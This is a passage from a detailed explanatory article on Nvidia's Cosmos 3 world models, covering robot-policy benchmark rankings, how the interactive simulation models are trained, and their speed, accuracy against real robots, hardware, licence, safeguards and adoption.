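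$$\sqrt{122.1^2 + 43^2} \approx 129$$

Twenty comparisons were enough to show that Nvidia's policy was good, but too few to show that it was the best. Its 85-point lead over Spirit v1.6, a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI, is only two thirds of the uncertainty in that lead. If the errors follow a bell curve, there was about a one-in-four chance that Spirit was the better policy. The 315-point lead over π0.5 is two and a half times its uncertainty and therefore much more reliable.

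Within days, Spirit AI announced that its model had overtaken Nvidia's policy, with 1,924 points to 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, also reported the announcement, which Spirit AI presented as the first time a Chinese model had topped the list. Unless the scores had become much less uncertain in the meantime, Spirit AI's 43-point lead is no better evidence for its model than the earlier 85-point lead was for Nvidia's.

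Later in June, Pertsch (2026), one of the ranking's maintainers, wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation over the previous weeks and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. The statement does not name a team. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. An evaluator who finished only the comparisons that were going well for a favoured policy would raise its rating. RoboArena has since marked policies with few comparisons.

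MolmoSpaces, from the research institute AI2, tests policies in simulation on tasks such as picking up objects and opening or closing things, while systematically varying the conditions. On 20 June, Nvidia's policy ranked first across all eleven sets of manipulation tasks, with a success rate of 39.0 per cent. This is an "oracle" rate, which usually means that an attempt counts if the robot reached the goal at any moment, even if it then dropped the object. Nvidia submitted the same model with the same settings as for the other two benchmarks. Because Nvidia neither created the test nor tuned the policy for it, the result is better evidence than the RoboLab score that the policy works outside familiar conditions.

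### Rankings by December 2026

Six months later, Nvidia's policy no longer leads RoboLab, Nvidia's own benchmark. On the leaderboard Nvidia published in early December, ten entries score higher than the policy's 36.8 per cent with default instructions. The policy is listed in eighth place because near-equal scores count as ties.

| Policy | Type | Size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | Not listed | 86.0% |
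| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | Not listed | 57.1% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | World-action model | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | World-action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge policy | World-action model | 4 billion | 22.9% |

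FLUX 3 Action is the same type of policy as Nvidia's and less than half its size, but it completes more tasks. Nvidia's larger version clearly beat π0.5, but the smaller Edge version ranks below it, even though π0.5 is slightly smaller than Edge. Nvidia has paused submissions while it revises the process, so the rankings may not change for a while.

Unlike a trained policy, the top two entries use a general language model to write code that controls the robot. The model can read and correct that code when something goes wrong. Docca calls this approach agentic robotics. AMP1 completed 2,579 of 3,000 attempts this way. It also uses depth measurements, which Nvidia's policy does not. On complex tasks, which require several steps in the right order, AMP1 succeeded in 79.1 per cent of attempts and Nvidia's policy in 25.3 per cent.

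The same change appears across many benchmarks. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines them into one index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have overtaken every model built specifically for robots and now hold the first two places. Nine of the ten highest-ranked entries came out within the three months before the November report, so any lead from June was unlikely to last.

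Trained policies are still faster and cheaper than language-model agents. According to Playground, the best language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. RoboLab lists how fast each policy moves the gripper, but not how long an agent takes to work out its next step. A simulator can wait for the agent's answer, but a real robot that has to react within a second or two, for example to a falling cup, still needs something like Nvidia's policy. An agent could also plan the steps and leave the movements to such a policy. VoLo, the one RoboLab entry labelled as a combination of an agent and a vision-language-action model, scores 28.2 per cent, about the same as π0.5 on its own.

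## How the interactive simulation models work

To test a robot's policy, a live simulator has to accept a few actions, show the resulting camera images and wait for the next actions. The Cosmos 3 generator from June cannot do this because it removes noise from a whole clip at once, in 50 steps by default. No frame is ready until the whole clip is finished, and the software needs all the actions before it starts.

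The general Cosmos 3 model is also slow. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, Nvidia timed it on 20-second clips of a simulated robot. On one GB200 GPU, it took 43 seconds to generate each block of about 120 frames, or four seconds of video. If the gripper missed a cup, the policy would receive the frames showing the miss 43 seconds later, after it had already output four more seconds of movement.

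### The four November models

Nvidia built all four models from Nano, so each has 16 billion parameters. Their full names begin with "Cosmos3-Nano".

| Model | Input | Output | Generated at a time | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer-Auto | Text and driving maps, with an optional first picture per camera | Up to 11 camera views and lidar | Whole clip | Training data for vehicles |
| Sim-Auto | The same | The same | 12 frames per camera | Live driving simulation |
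| Sim-Transfer | Text and one control video, such as a depth map | One camera view | 4 frames | Realistic images of a simulated robot's surroundings |
| Sim-Bimanual | A first picture, text and movements of a camera, hands or robot arms | One camera view | 8 frames | Predicting what a robot's actions will do |

Lidar is a laser scanner that measures distances. Transfer-Auto still works on whole clips, like the June generator. The three Sim models divide the video into short chunks and finish one before starting the next. With $z_j$ for chunk *j* and $c_j$ for the actions or control frames that belong to it, they generate a video of *J* chunks from the probabilities

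$$p(z_1,\dots,z_J \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} p(z_j \mid z_{1},\dots,z_{j-1},\; c_1,\dots,c_j)$$

Each chunk depends only on earlier chunks and the controls up to that point, but frames within a chunk influence each other in both directions. The software stores the attention keys and values of finished chunks so the network does not have to reprocess those chunks at every denoising step.

Shorter chunks let the model respond sooner, while longer ones give it more frames to coordinate. Sim-Auto's chunk length also has to suit both its cameras, which produce 7.5 latent frames a second, and its lidar, which produces 10 sweeps a second. The two align every 0.4 seconds, after three latent frames and four sweeps.

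### Physics from a simulator or from the network

Sim-Transfer uses a conventional simulator for the physics. The policy moves the robot, the simulator calculates contacts and positions, and the model turns the resulting depth map into a realistic camera view, which the policy uses to choose its next action. If the gripper misses a cup, the cup stays on the table in the simulator, regardless of what the generated image shows.

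Nvidia lists five kinds of failure in the generated video: the image deteriorates over time, objects appear from nowhere, colours and textures change, shapes deform, or the video departs from its control input. A sound policy will fail if it reaches for a cup that the model added by mistake. Sim-Transfer also reproduces the simulator's mistakes, so a box with too little friction will slide too far, even if the video looks realistic.

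Sim-Bimanual predicts video frames directly from a starting picture and 59 numbers per frame, nine for the camera's movement and 25 for each hand or gripper. It doesn't use a simulator, so nobody has to build a scene, but the generated video is the only record of where things are. The model can make a cup rise with a gripper that never touched it, or lose an object that passes behind an arm, with no stored position to correct the mistake.

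Captions could make such errors worse. The original caption of one Nvidia test video described a gripper lifting a pair of slippers. A model trained on many captions like this could learn to show the lift even when the supplied actions would make the gripper miss. Nvidia therefore had a language model rewrite the captions of its robot and hand recordings to describe only the starting scene, such as where the slippers stood.

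### How errors build up

Because each chunk starts from the model's own earlier output, small errors can grow into drift. Suppose the model draws a cup half a pixel too far to the right in every chunk and also enlarges the error it inherits by 5 per cent. After *n* chunks, the error in pixels is

$$e_n = 1.05\,e_{n-1} + 0.5 = 10\,(1.05^n - 1)$$

Suppose each chunk adds half a pixel of new error and the model enlarges the inherited error by 5 per cent each time. The total error is then 6 pixels after 10 chunks and 105 after 50, which is about 13 seconds of video with Sim-Bimanual's eight-frame chunks at 30 frames a second. If the model instead shrinks the inherited error by 5 per cent each time, the total is 4 pixels after 10 chunks and never exceeds 10. The new error per chunk is the same in both cases, so the long-term result depends on whether the model enlarges or shrinks the error it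 inherits.

A model trained only on real recordings is always given correct earlier frames, so it does not learn to continue from frames that contain errors. Nvidia addresses this problem in the last of four training stages.

### The four training stages

In the first stage, **adaptation**, the model learns the new kind of data and controls while still denoising whole clips. For Sim-Bimanual, this stage took 35,000 training steps on clips of up to 30 seconds, many more steps than the later stages.

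**Causal training.** Nvidia then blocks the network's attention to later chunks. The network learns to generate each chunk from the real frames before it, a method called teacher forcing. It still needs many denoising steps.

**Distillation.** In this stage, a student network learns to reach in four steps the result that its teacher reaches in many. For a noisy chunk $x_\sigma$ at noise level $\sigma$, the student uses its velocity estimate $\hat{v}$ to jump straight to a clean chunk:

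$$f(x_\sigma, \sigma) = x_\sigma - \sigma\,\hat{v}$$

An ordinary flow-matching model produces a blur if it jumps from pure noise to a clean video in one step. Nvidia uses consistency distillation, which trains the student to produce one specific video instead. The teacher takes a small step from $x_\sigma$ to a slightly cleaner version, and the student has to predict the same clean chunk from both. At a noise level of zero, the prediction is correct by definition. Because predictions at neighbouring noise levels must agree, training extends the correct prediction level by level up to pure noise.

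A single jump from pure noise to a clean chunk is still imprecise, so Sim-Transfer makes four. After the first prediction, it adds fresh noise to bring the level to 0.94 and predicts again, then repeats this at 0.83 and 0.63. The student learns from a teacher that uses guidance, which builds the effect of guidance into the student's weights, so it needs one run of the network per step, compared with three for video transfer in June.

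Nvidia's *Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video-4Step* describes a version of the model that animates pictures in four steps. This version has no input for a robot's actions, so taking fewer steps doesn't by itself make it interactive.

**Self-forcing.** The student now generates long videos from its own earlier chunks, so it trains on inputs that contain its own mistakes. These videos have no matching real video to compare them with, because a slightly different start leads to a different continuation. Nvidia adds noise to the student's video and uses two other networks to remove it. One is the frozen model from the adaptation stage, which learned from real videos. The other trains continually on the student's output. If the student tends to draw melted cups, the second network will restore melted cups, while the first will restore proper ones. The difference between their results gives the direction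 in which to change the student.

With too little of this training, Sim-Auto's videos contained floating objects, and with too much they flickered. Nvidia settled on 300 updates of the student.

The researchers compared the four stages of Sim-Bimanual on 30 robot recordings. They measured video quality with the PAIBench-G score and used PSNR to measure how closely the pixels matched the recording.

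| After this stage | Denoising steps | Video quality | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 35 | 73.4 | 13.5 |
| Causal training | 35 | 72.4 | 12.5 |
| Distillation | 4 | 72.4 | 11.8 |
| Self-forcing | 4 | 74.3 | 13.5 |

Self-forcing recovered everything the previous two stages had lost. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself or from using only higher-resolution clips in this stage. Sim-Transfer recovered less. Its score for following edges fell from 0.47 to 0.30 in causal training and ended at 0.34.

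### Speed

The table gives the published speeds for video meant to play at 30 frames a second.

| Model | GPUs | Picture size | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Bimanual | 1 GB300 | 640 × 352 | 48.1 |
| Sim-Transfer | 1 GB200 | 640 × 640 | 15.9 |
| Sim-Auto, one camera | 1 GB200 | 832 × 480 | 32.6 |
| Sim-Auto, seven cameras | 32 GB200 | 832 × 480 each | 23.2 |
| Sim-Auto, seven cameras and lidar | 16 GB200 | 832 × 480 each | 16.7 |

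Only Sim-Bimanual and the single-camera version of Sim-Auto run in real time. Sim-Bimanual's frame rate depends on a simplified decoder that turns latents into images. With the standard decoder, it reaches 35 frames a second.

Sim-Transfer uses four denoising steps instead of 50, but before Nvidia optimised the code it was only 3.6 times as fast as the general model, generating 9.9 frames a second compared with 2.8 on the same clips. After each chunk, the network has to process the finished frames again to store their keys and values. In Sim-Bimanual, this takes 69 milliseconds, compared with 89 for all four denoising steps. With Sim-Transfer, the wait for new frames improved far more than the overall speed, falling from 43 seconds to 0.4, mainly because the model returns four frames at a time instead of about 120.

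Frame rate is also different from response time. Sim-Bimanual can't start generating a chunk until it has all eight actions. If they arrive one by one at 30 a second, the first waits about a quarter of a second for the others, and generation adds another sixth of a second. This delay would bother a person steering the robot, but a policy test can pause the simulated clock until the picture is ready.

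### Run length and picture quality

Nvidia tested Sim-Bimanual on 30-second robot videos and one-minute camera flights. The model keeps only 64 latent frames in memory, about 8.5 seconds at 30 frames a second. Eight always come from the start of the video and the rest are the most recent. If the camera first shows a cup after five seconds, then turns away for ten, the model no longer has any frames of the cup to redraw it from.

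Sim-Auto ran for an hour on each of two driving scenes, with the same maps and captions repeating. The automatic scores for sharpness and consistency showed no lasting decline. But Nvidia writes that objects can look worse and move less plausibly over long runs, so the scores evidently don't capture some of the faults that matter in a driving test.

On the 30-second robot videos, Sim-Bimanual beat DreamDojo, another world model for robots, on every measure. Its PSNR on the larger of two test sets was 14.4 decibels, against 12.4 for the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo. These scores mean typical pixel errors of 19 and 24 per cent of the full brightness range, so neither model reproduces the recording closely. PSNR can fall sharply because of a slightly misplaced camera but barely change after a missed grasp, which may affect very few pixels.

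Sim-Transfer follows its controls better than the general Cosmos 3 model, with an edge score of 0.34 against 0.21 and a depth error 26 per cent lower. *Cosmos 3* reported an edge score of 0.49 for Nano on what appears to be the same set of clips, so Nvidia must have changed the scoring or the settings. On 20-second runs, the general model produced technically better pictures and more stable geometry.

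Sim-Auto gives up some video quality for speed. People rated 319 of its driving videos from 1 to 3, where 1 means severe faults or any physically impossible event. The average was 1.39, so at least 61 per cent of the videos got the lowest rating. Transfer-Auto averaged 1.72, and the older Transfer 2.5 averaged 1.65. Sim-Auto did place road users more accurately than Transfer 2.5. On a scale where 1 means none missing and none invented, it scored 0.85 against 0.74 for vehicles and 0.39 against 0.14 for pedestrians, though 0.39 is still too low for testing whether a car brakes for people.

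### A robot policy in the loop

Nvidia also ran a robot policy on Sim-Transfer's images. The policy, a version of GR00T trained on 402 real demonstrations, controlled a simulated humanoid in Isaac Lab that had to put an apple on a plate. It received either Isaac's own rendered images or Sim-Transfer's realistic ones, from the same 32 starting positions. Nvidia repeated this with six versions of the policy, saved at different points in its training.

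| Policy's training steps | Successes with Isaac's images | Successes with Sim-Transfer's images |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 12 |
| 15,000 | 22 | 27 |
| 20,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 30,000 | 18 | 18 |
| 40,000 | 17 | 19 |

Nvidia emphasises the third row, where the success rate rose from 69 to 84 per cent. But the researchers had refined Sim-Transfer's prompt using that version of the policy and the same 32 starting positions. Across the other five versions, the policy succeeded 92 times with Isaac's images and 90 times with Sim-Transfer's. The experiment shows that the loop works, but not that realistic images help.

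A test environment is good if its scores match those on a real robot, so a higher score would not in itself be an improvement. Nvidia did not run this task on a real robot. For Sim-Bimanual, it only replayed prepared actions, without a policy that reacts to the generated images.

### Comparing scores with real robots

Other researchers have run the same policies in a world model and on real robots, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats this correlation as a key measure of such a simulator. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their world model preserved the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well, but had trouble with objects that the robot handled.

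The highest published agreement between simulated and real success rates comes from the version of Nano in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, which was trained on failures as well as successes. Across six policies with 90 attempts each, the correlation was 0.983, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. However, the model was given the actions that each policy had taken in the real attempt. Those actions reveal much of the outcome, because a robot that lifts its arm and moves to the bowl has probably grasped the block, and one that goes back down has probably dropped it. The policies also never had to react to generated images, so errors in the images could not affect their actions.

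Agreement is lower when the policy acts inside the generated world. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 generated attempts per policy. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation over four tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when the researchers trained the model on state data as well as pictures and touch. With 20 real attempts, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Such tests can separate a good policy from a bad one, but they can't reliably rank two versions that differ by only a few points, as developers often need to do.

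### Failures that look like successes

Correlation also can't be used to detect an error that affects every policy equally. If three policies succeed 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time in reality and 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time in the generated world, the correlation is 1, even though each simulated rate is 20 percentage points too high. Learned simulators tend to overestimate success in this way. Tasks were easier in both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) than on the real robot, although the comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy.

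*DreamTrue* (2026) attributes inflated success rates to failed grasps that the generated video shows as successes. It measures true success rates in a conventional simulator, not on a real robot. Based on a line fitted to the results of existing world models, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent would be rated at 18 per cent, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent at 91 per cent. The rates of bad policies are inflated most because these policies have more failures that the model can show as successes. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

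A world model that turns failures into successes can rank policies in the wrong order, because policies fail in different ways and some gain more from the error than others. Suppose policy A succeeds half the time and otherwise misses the cup by a wide margin, while policy B succeeds 30 per cent of the time and otherwise only just misses. If the world model turns half of the near misses into grasps, B scores 65 per cent and A still scores 50. Training a policy by trial and error in that world would be worse than testing it there, because the policy would be rewarded for near misses and learn to produce more of them.

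Using fewer denoising steps can also reverse a ranking of robot policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA when run with two steps, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. The affected models used latents trained only to reconstruct pictures. Nvidia's November models are trained to run in four steps, so they may not have this problem, but Nvidia has not compared their policy rankings with results from real robots.

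## Model sizes, hardware, licence and adoption

The interactive models from November all have 16 billion parameters, which is the middle of Cosmos 3's three sizes. Edge can run on a computer inside a robot, while Super needs data-centre chips. The hardware recommendations below come from *Model Matrix*, a page in NVIDIA's Cosmos documentation.

| | Edge | Nano | Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
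| Underlying transformer | 2 billion, 28 layers | 8 billion, 36 layers | 32 billion, 64 layers |
| Starting model | Nvidia's own language model | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Memory for the weights | About 9 GB | About 32 GB | About 128 GB |
| Recommended hardware | Jetson AGX Orin or Thor, RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000, H100 or B200 | H200, B200 or GB200 |

Each model has twice as many parameters as its underlying transformer because the reasoner and the generator have separate weights.

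The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter, the only number format Nvidia has tested. Super's weights would fit in one H200's 141 GB of memory but leave little room for the video. Nvidia's H200 examples for generating video with Super use two or eight GPUs.

### Generation times

Nvidia has published times for all three sizes, but not under the same conditions.

| Model | Hardware | Picture size | Time per clip |
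|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 8 H200s | Probably 1280 × 720 | 55 seconds |
| Super | 2 H200s | Probably 1280 × 720 | 3 minutes |
| Nano | 1 H100 | 480p | About 71 seconds |
| Edge | 1 H100 | 480p | 28 seconds |
| Edge | 1 Jetson AGX Thor | 832 × 480 | 138 seconds |

The times for Super are from its *Cosmos 3* model card, which lists 50 denoising steps but not the picture size. The sample requests on the same card are for 189 frames at 1280 by 720. Nano's time is 189 frames divided by its measured speed of 2.66 frames a second.

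*Cosmos3-Edge checkpoint and inference recipe update* (jjf233, 2026), a notice on Edge's download page, reports that Edge generated 6.71 frames a second, about 2.5 times as many as Nano on the same type of chip. Some of this advantage may come from Edge's recipe, which has only 20 denoising steps, but the notice does not say how many Nano uses.

Edge scored 81.1 on PAIBench-G and Nano scored 82.4, but that benchmark barely separates good models from mediocre ones. On Physics-IQ, Edge scored 34.1 and Nano 41.2, so developers who need accurate motion lose more accuracy by choosing Edge than the PAIBench-G scores suggest.

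### Which optimisations matter most

Cutting the number of denoising steps saves the most time. Nvidia has released versions of Super that make images or animate pictures in four steps instead of 50, but each does only one of these tasks.

The model also saves time by running the reasoner once per video and reusing its output at every step. *Cosmos 3* calls the reduction in time per step substantial but gives no figure. A rough token count suggests that this reuse should help much more with still images than with long videos. A 1,000-token prompt makes up 72 per cent of the sequence for a single 832 by 480 image, which has 390 tokens, but only 5 per cent for a 189-frame clip at the same resolution, which has 18,720.

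With eight H200s instead of two, Super finishes a clip about 3.3 times as fast, but total chip time per clip rises from 6 minutes to 7.3. A team that wants thousands of clips would therefore do better to split its chips into pairs, with each pair generating separate clips.

Other techniques help mainly with small jobs. Image generation ran 30 to 60 per cent faster when a series of GPU instructions was recorded and replayed together, so that the main processor did not have to issue each one. Processing several clips at once raised output by 8 to 55 per cent at the lowest resolution, but by no more than 5 per cent at 480p, where one clip already keeps the GPU busy.

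Storing the weights in fewer bits would save memory and time. The serving software can already do this, but Nvidia's model cards do not list it as officially supported, and in August Nvidia still described ready-made compressed versions as coming soon.

### Edge on a Jetson Thor

Nvidia trained Edge's language model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens from the data used for Nemotron, its own family of language models. Its design largely follows Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. On text tests, the model scored far above Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-2B in competition mathematics (76.3 against 22.9) and slightly below it in general knowledge (62.6 against 66.5).

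The finished reasoner has 2.4 billion parameters and can run without the generator. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Edge*, a page for developers who use Nvidia's robot computers, the reasoner generates 57.6 tokens a second on a Jetson AGX Thor. At that speed, a 128-token answer takes a little over two seconds. Nvidia recommends allowing at least 4,096 tokens for step-by-step reasoning, and using all 4,096 would take more than a minute. The reasoner is fast enough to plan a task or describe a scene, but long reasoning would take too long when a robot has to avoid a collision.

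Edge can also control a robot arm from a Thor. In a tutorial, Nvidia reports that the version trained for the Franka arm takes 1.53 seconds to plan 2.13 seconds of movement, so the next plan can be ready before the arm finishes the current one. But the tutorial's sample loop carries out only the first half of each plan, which lasts 1.07 seconds, and then computes another. An arm running this loop as written would stop and wait after every movement. To avoid the pause, a developer has to compute the next plan while the arm is still moving.

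Cheaper hardware would probably be too slow. The *Cosmos 3* model card lists 2.21 seconds for this policy on the next Thor module down, which is just over the limit.

Generating video is much slower. The Thor takes 138 seconds to generate a clip less than eight seconds long, according to the *Cosmos 3* model card for Edge. A robot can use Edge to answer questions and choose movements, but making training videos is better done on a larger computer.

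Adapting the model takes more hardware than running it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026) reports that developers can adapt Edge to a particular robot in about a day. In Nvidia's tutorial, a run of 60,000 steps took 68 hours on 256 GB200 data-centre chips. The tutorial's list of settings gives 10,000 steps instead, which would fit within a day, at about 11 hours, but only with the same number of chips running at the same speed. A smaller set of recordings might need less computation.

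### Whether Cosmos 3 is fully open

On its August information page, Nvidia calls Cosmos 3 "the world's first fully open omnimodel for physical AI". Developers can download much of the project, but not most of its training data.

| Part of the project | Released |
|---|---|
| Weights for all three sizes and the specialised versions | Yes |
| Code for training and running the models | Yes |
| Five simulated video datasets | Yes |
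| Cosmos-HUE, the benchmark with human judges | Yes |
| Filtered recordings of the Franka arm | Yes |
| The collection of images and videos for pre-training | No |
| 41,300 hours of first-person hand video | No |
| 10,000 hours of driving logs with recorded movement | No |

The hand videos and driving logs make up 84 per cent of the hours of recorded movement used in mid-training. Nvidia also withheld the driving logs underlying the reasoner's explanations of why a car brakes or turns.

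The model card gives more detail about the pre-training videos than the technical report does. It lists 340 million samples as "YouTube Video", and the generator trained on 348 million clips, so nearly all of them probably came from YouTube. Nvidia lists this collection as public, but the card does not identify the videos. The card describes the sources in general as publicly available and commercially permissive, but does not explain how this applies to YouTube. It gives a total of 393 datasets and names 11 of them.

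"Fully open" therefore fairly describes the finished models, which developers may inspect, change and train further, but not the training process. Nobody outside Nvidia can rebuild Cosmos 3 from scratch, check whether benchmark questions were in the training data, or measure how much the private recordings contributed.

### What the licence permits

Nvidia releases the weights and the main training code under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence for AI models. The first version of the licence lets people use, change and redistribute a model and its accompanying material, as long as they pass on the licence and the notices of origin. It places no conditions on how they use the model's output. Nvidia states in the Cosmos 3 model cards that the models are ready for commercial use. A company could therefore train Nano on data from its own robot and sell the result.

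Cosmos Curator and Cosmos Evaluator, the programs for selecting training videos and scoring generated ones, have a different licence, Apache 2.0. Nvidia advises developers to check the terms of each older Cosmos model.

### Alibaba's part in the models

Cosmos 3 uses Alibaba's Wan2.2 video compressor, and its Nano and Super models include weights from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL also generated 1.1 billion of the training captions, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image generated 14 million of the training images.

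Nvidia built Nano and Super by extending a capable existing vision-language model from Alibaba to generate video and actions. This origin matters to buyers whose rules exclude Chinese models. Edge's reasoner doesn't use Alibaba's weights, but *Cosmos 3* describes the same compressor, Alibaba's Wan2.2, for the whole family.

### Limits and safeguards

In the model cards, Nvidia says Cosmos 3 can produce unstable motion, unrealistic collisions, badly timed sound and actions that drift away from the robot's true state. Nvidia attributes the physical errors to the lack of an explicit physics simulator and warns that they get worse in long or high-resolution videos. It also warns that quality falls in unfamiliar surroundings and "safety-critical edge cases". Yet one of the main reasons for using Cosmos 3 is to generate dangerous events that cameras rarely record, so developers have to check these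 scenes more carefully than ordinary ones.

Nvidia writes that nobody should treat the output as "safety-certified decision making", and that robots and vehicles need further testing and separate safeguards.

The software's safeguards deal with offensive or private content. Before training, Nvidia checked its data against databases of known child abuse material and intimate pictures shared without consent. It used classifiers and keyword searches to find violence, hate speech and other harmful content, and people reviewed selected datasets. Nvidia acknowledges that some harmful material may remain.

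When a developer runs the model, a package called Cosmos-Guardrail1 checks the prompt with a list of banned words and a text classifier. A second classifier checks the video, and another program blurs faces. These checks are on by default, but a developer can turn them off with a setting included in the sample requests. None of them tests whether a generated collision is realistic or a robot's movement is safe.

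Nvidia's documentation is inconsistent about blurring. The August page lists it as a default, but according to the model cards, people in an input picture will not be blurred in generated videos. Developers who upload footage of real people should check the output.

### The Coalition and the named adopters

Nvidia launched the Cosmos Coalition together with the models. Its six founding members are Agile Robots, Black Forest Labs, Generalist, LTX, Runway and Skild AI. Members contribute models, research and evaluation methods, and train on Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Some of them also compete with Cosmos 3. LTX and Runway make video models, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action beats Nvidia's policy on RoboLab.

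In July, more than 20 Japanese companies announced that they intended to join, SiliconANGLE reported. They include the robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, as well as Sony, Hitachi and Honda's research company. An intention to join does not mean that a company uses the model in a product.

Nvidia's August page also lists 40 organisations as users of Cosmos, including General Motors, Uber, Figure AI, Xiaomi and the Toyota Research Institute, though one entry, CARLA, is a driving simulator. The list covers Cosmos as a whole, so some may use only the older models. It does not show how each one uses Cosmos, or whether a robot or vehicle in daily service depends on it.

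The most specific example is Aigen, which builds weeding machines. According to Nvidia's tutorial, Aigen trained Cosmos further to generate pictures of different crops and weeds, and its weeding system then performed well with only 1 per cent real data. Nvidia does not give the system's accuracy, compare the result with using more real pictures, or name the Cosmos version.

Two of the Japanese projects were unfinished in July. SoftBank was building a development platform on Cosmos, Omniverse and Isaac Sim, and Fujitsu was working on a shared control system with the three robot makers. Other companies in the same announcement were using different Nvidia products. Groove X, for instance, uses Jetson computers in its companion robots.

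Super's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, recorded about 135,000 downloads in one month and listed nine further-trained versions. The downloads suggest that many developers have at least tried the model. But one team or automated system can download the files many times, and neither number measures how many companies use Super.

### Why Nvidia gives the model away

Nvidia says it aims to speed up open research and the use of physical AI. It also has a commercial motive, since it earns money when developers buy or rent the chips that run the models. The model cards list only Nvidia chips as supported hardware. The underlying software, including the CUDA programming platform, remains proprietary.

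A free model can lead to hardware sales at several stages. A robotics company may rent data-centre chips to train Nano on its own recordings, use more of them to generate video, and then put a Jetson in every robot it sells. Nvidia announced Edge alongside two new Jetson modules, according to SiliconANGLE. Charging for the weights would bring in some money but could discourage developers from starting projects that later need far more expensive hardware.

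Developers still benefit from the free weights and can move the models to another company's chips, but they would have to adapt and test the software themselves.
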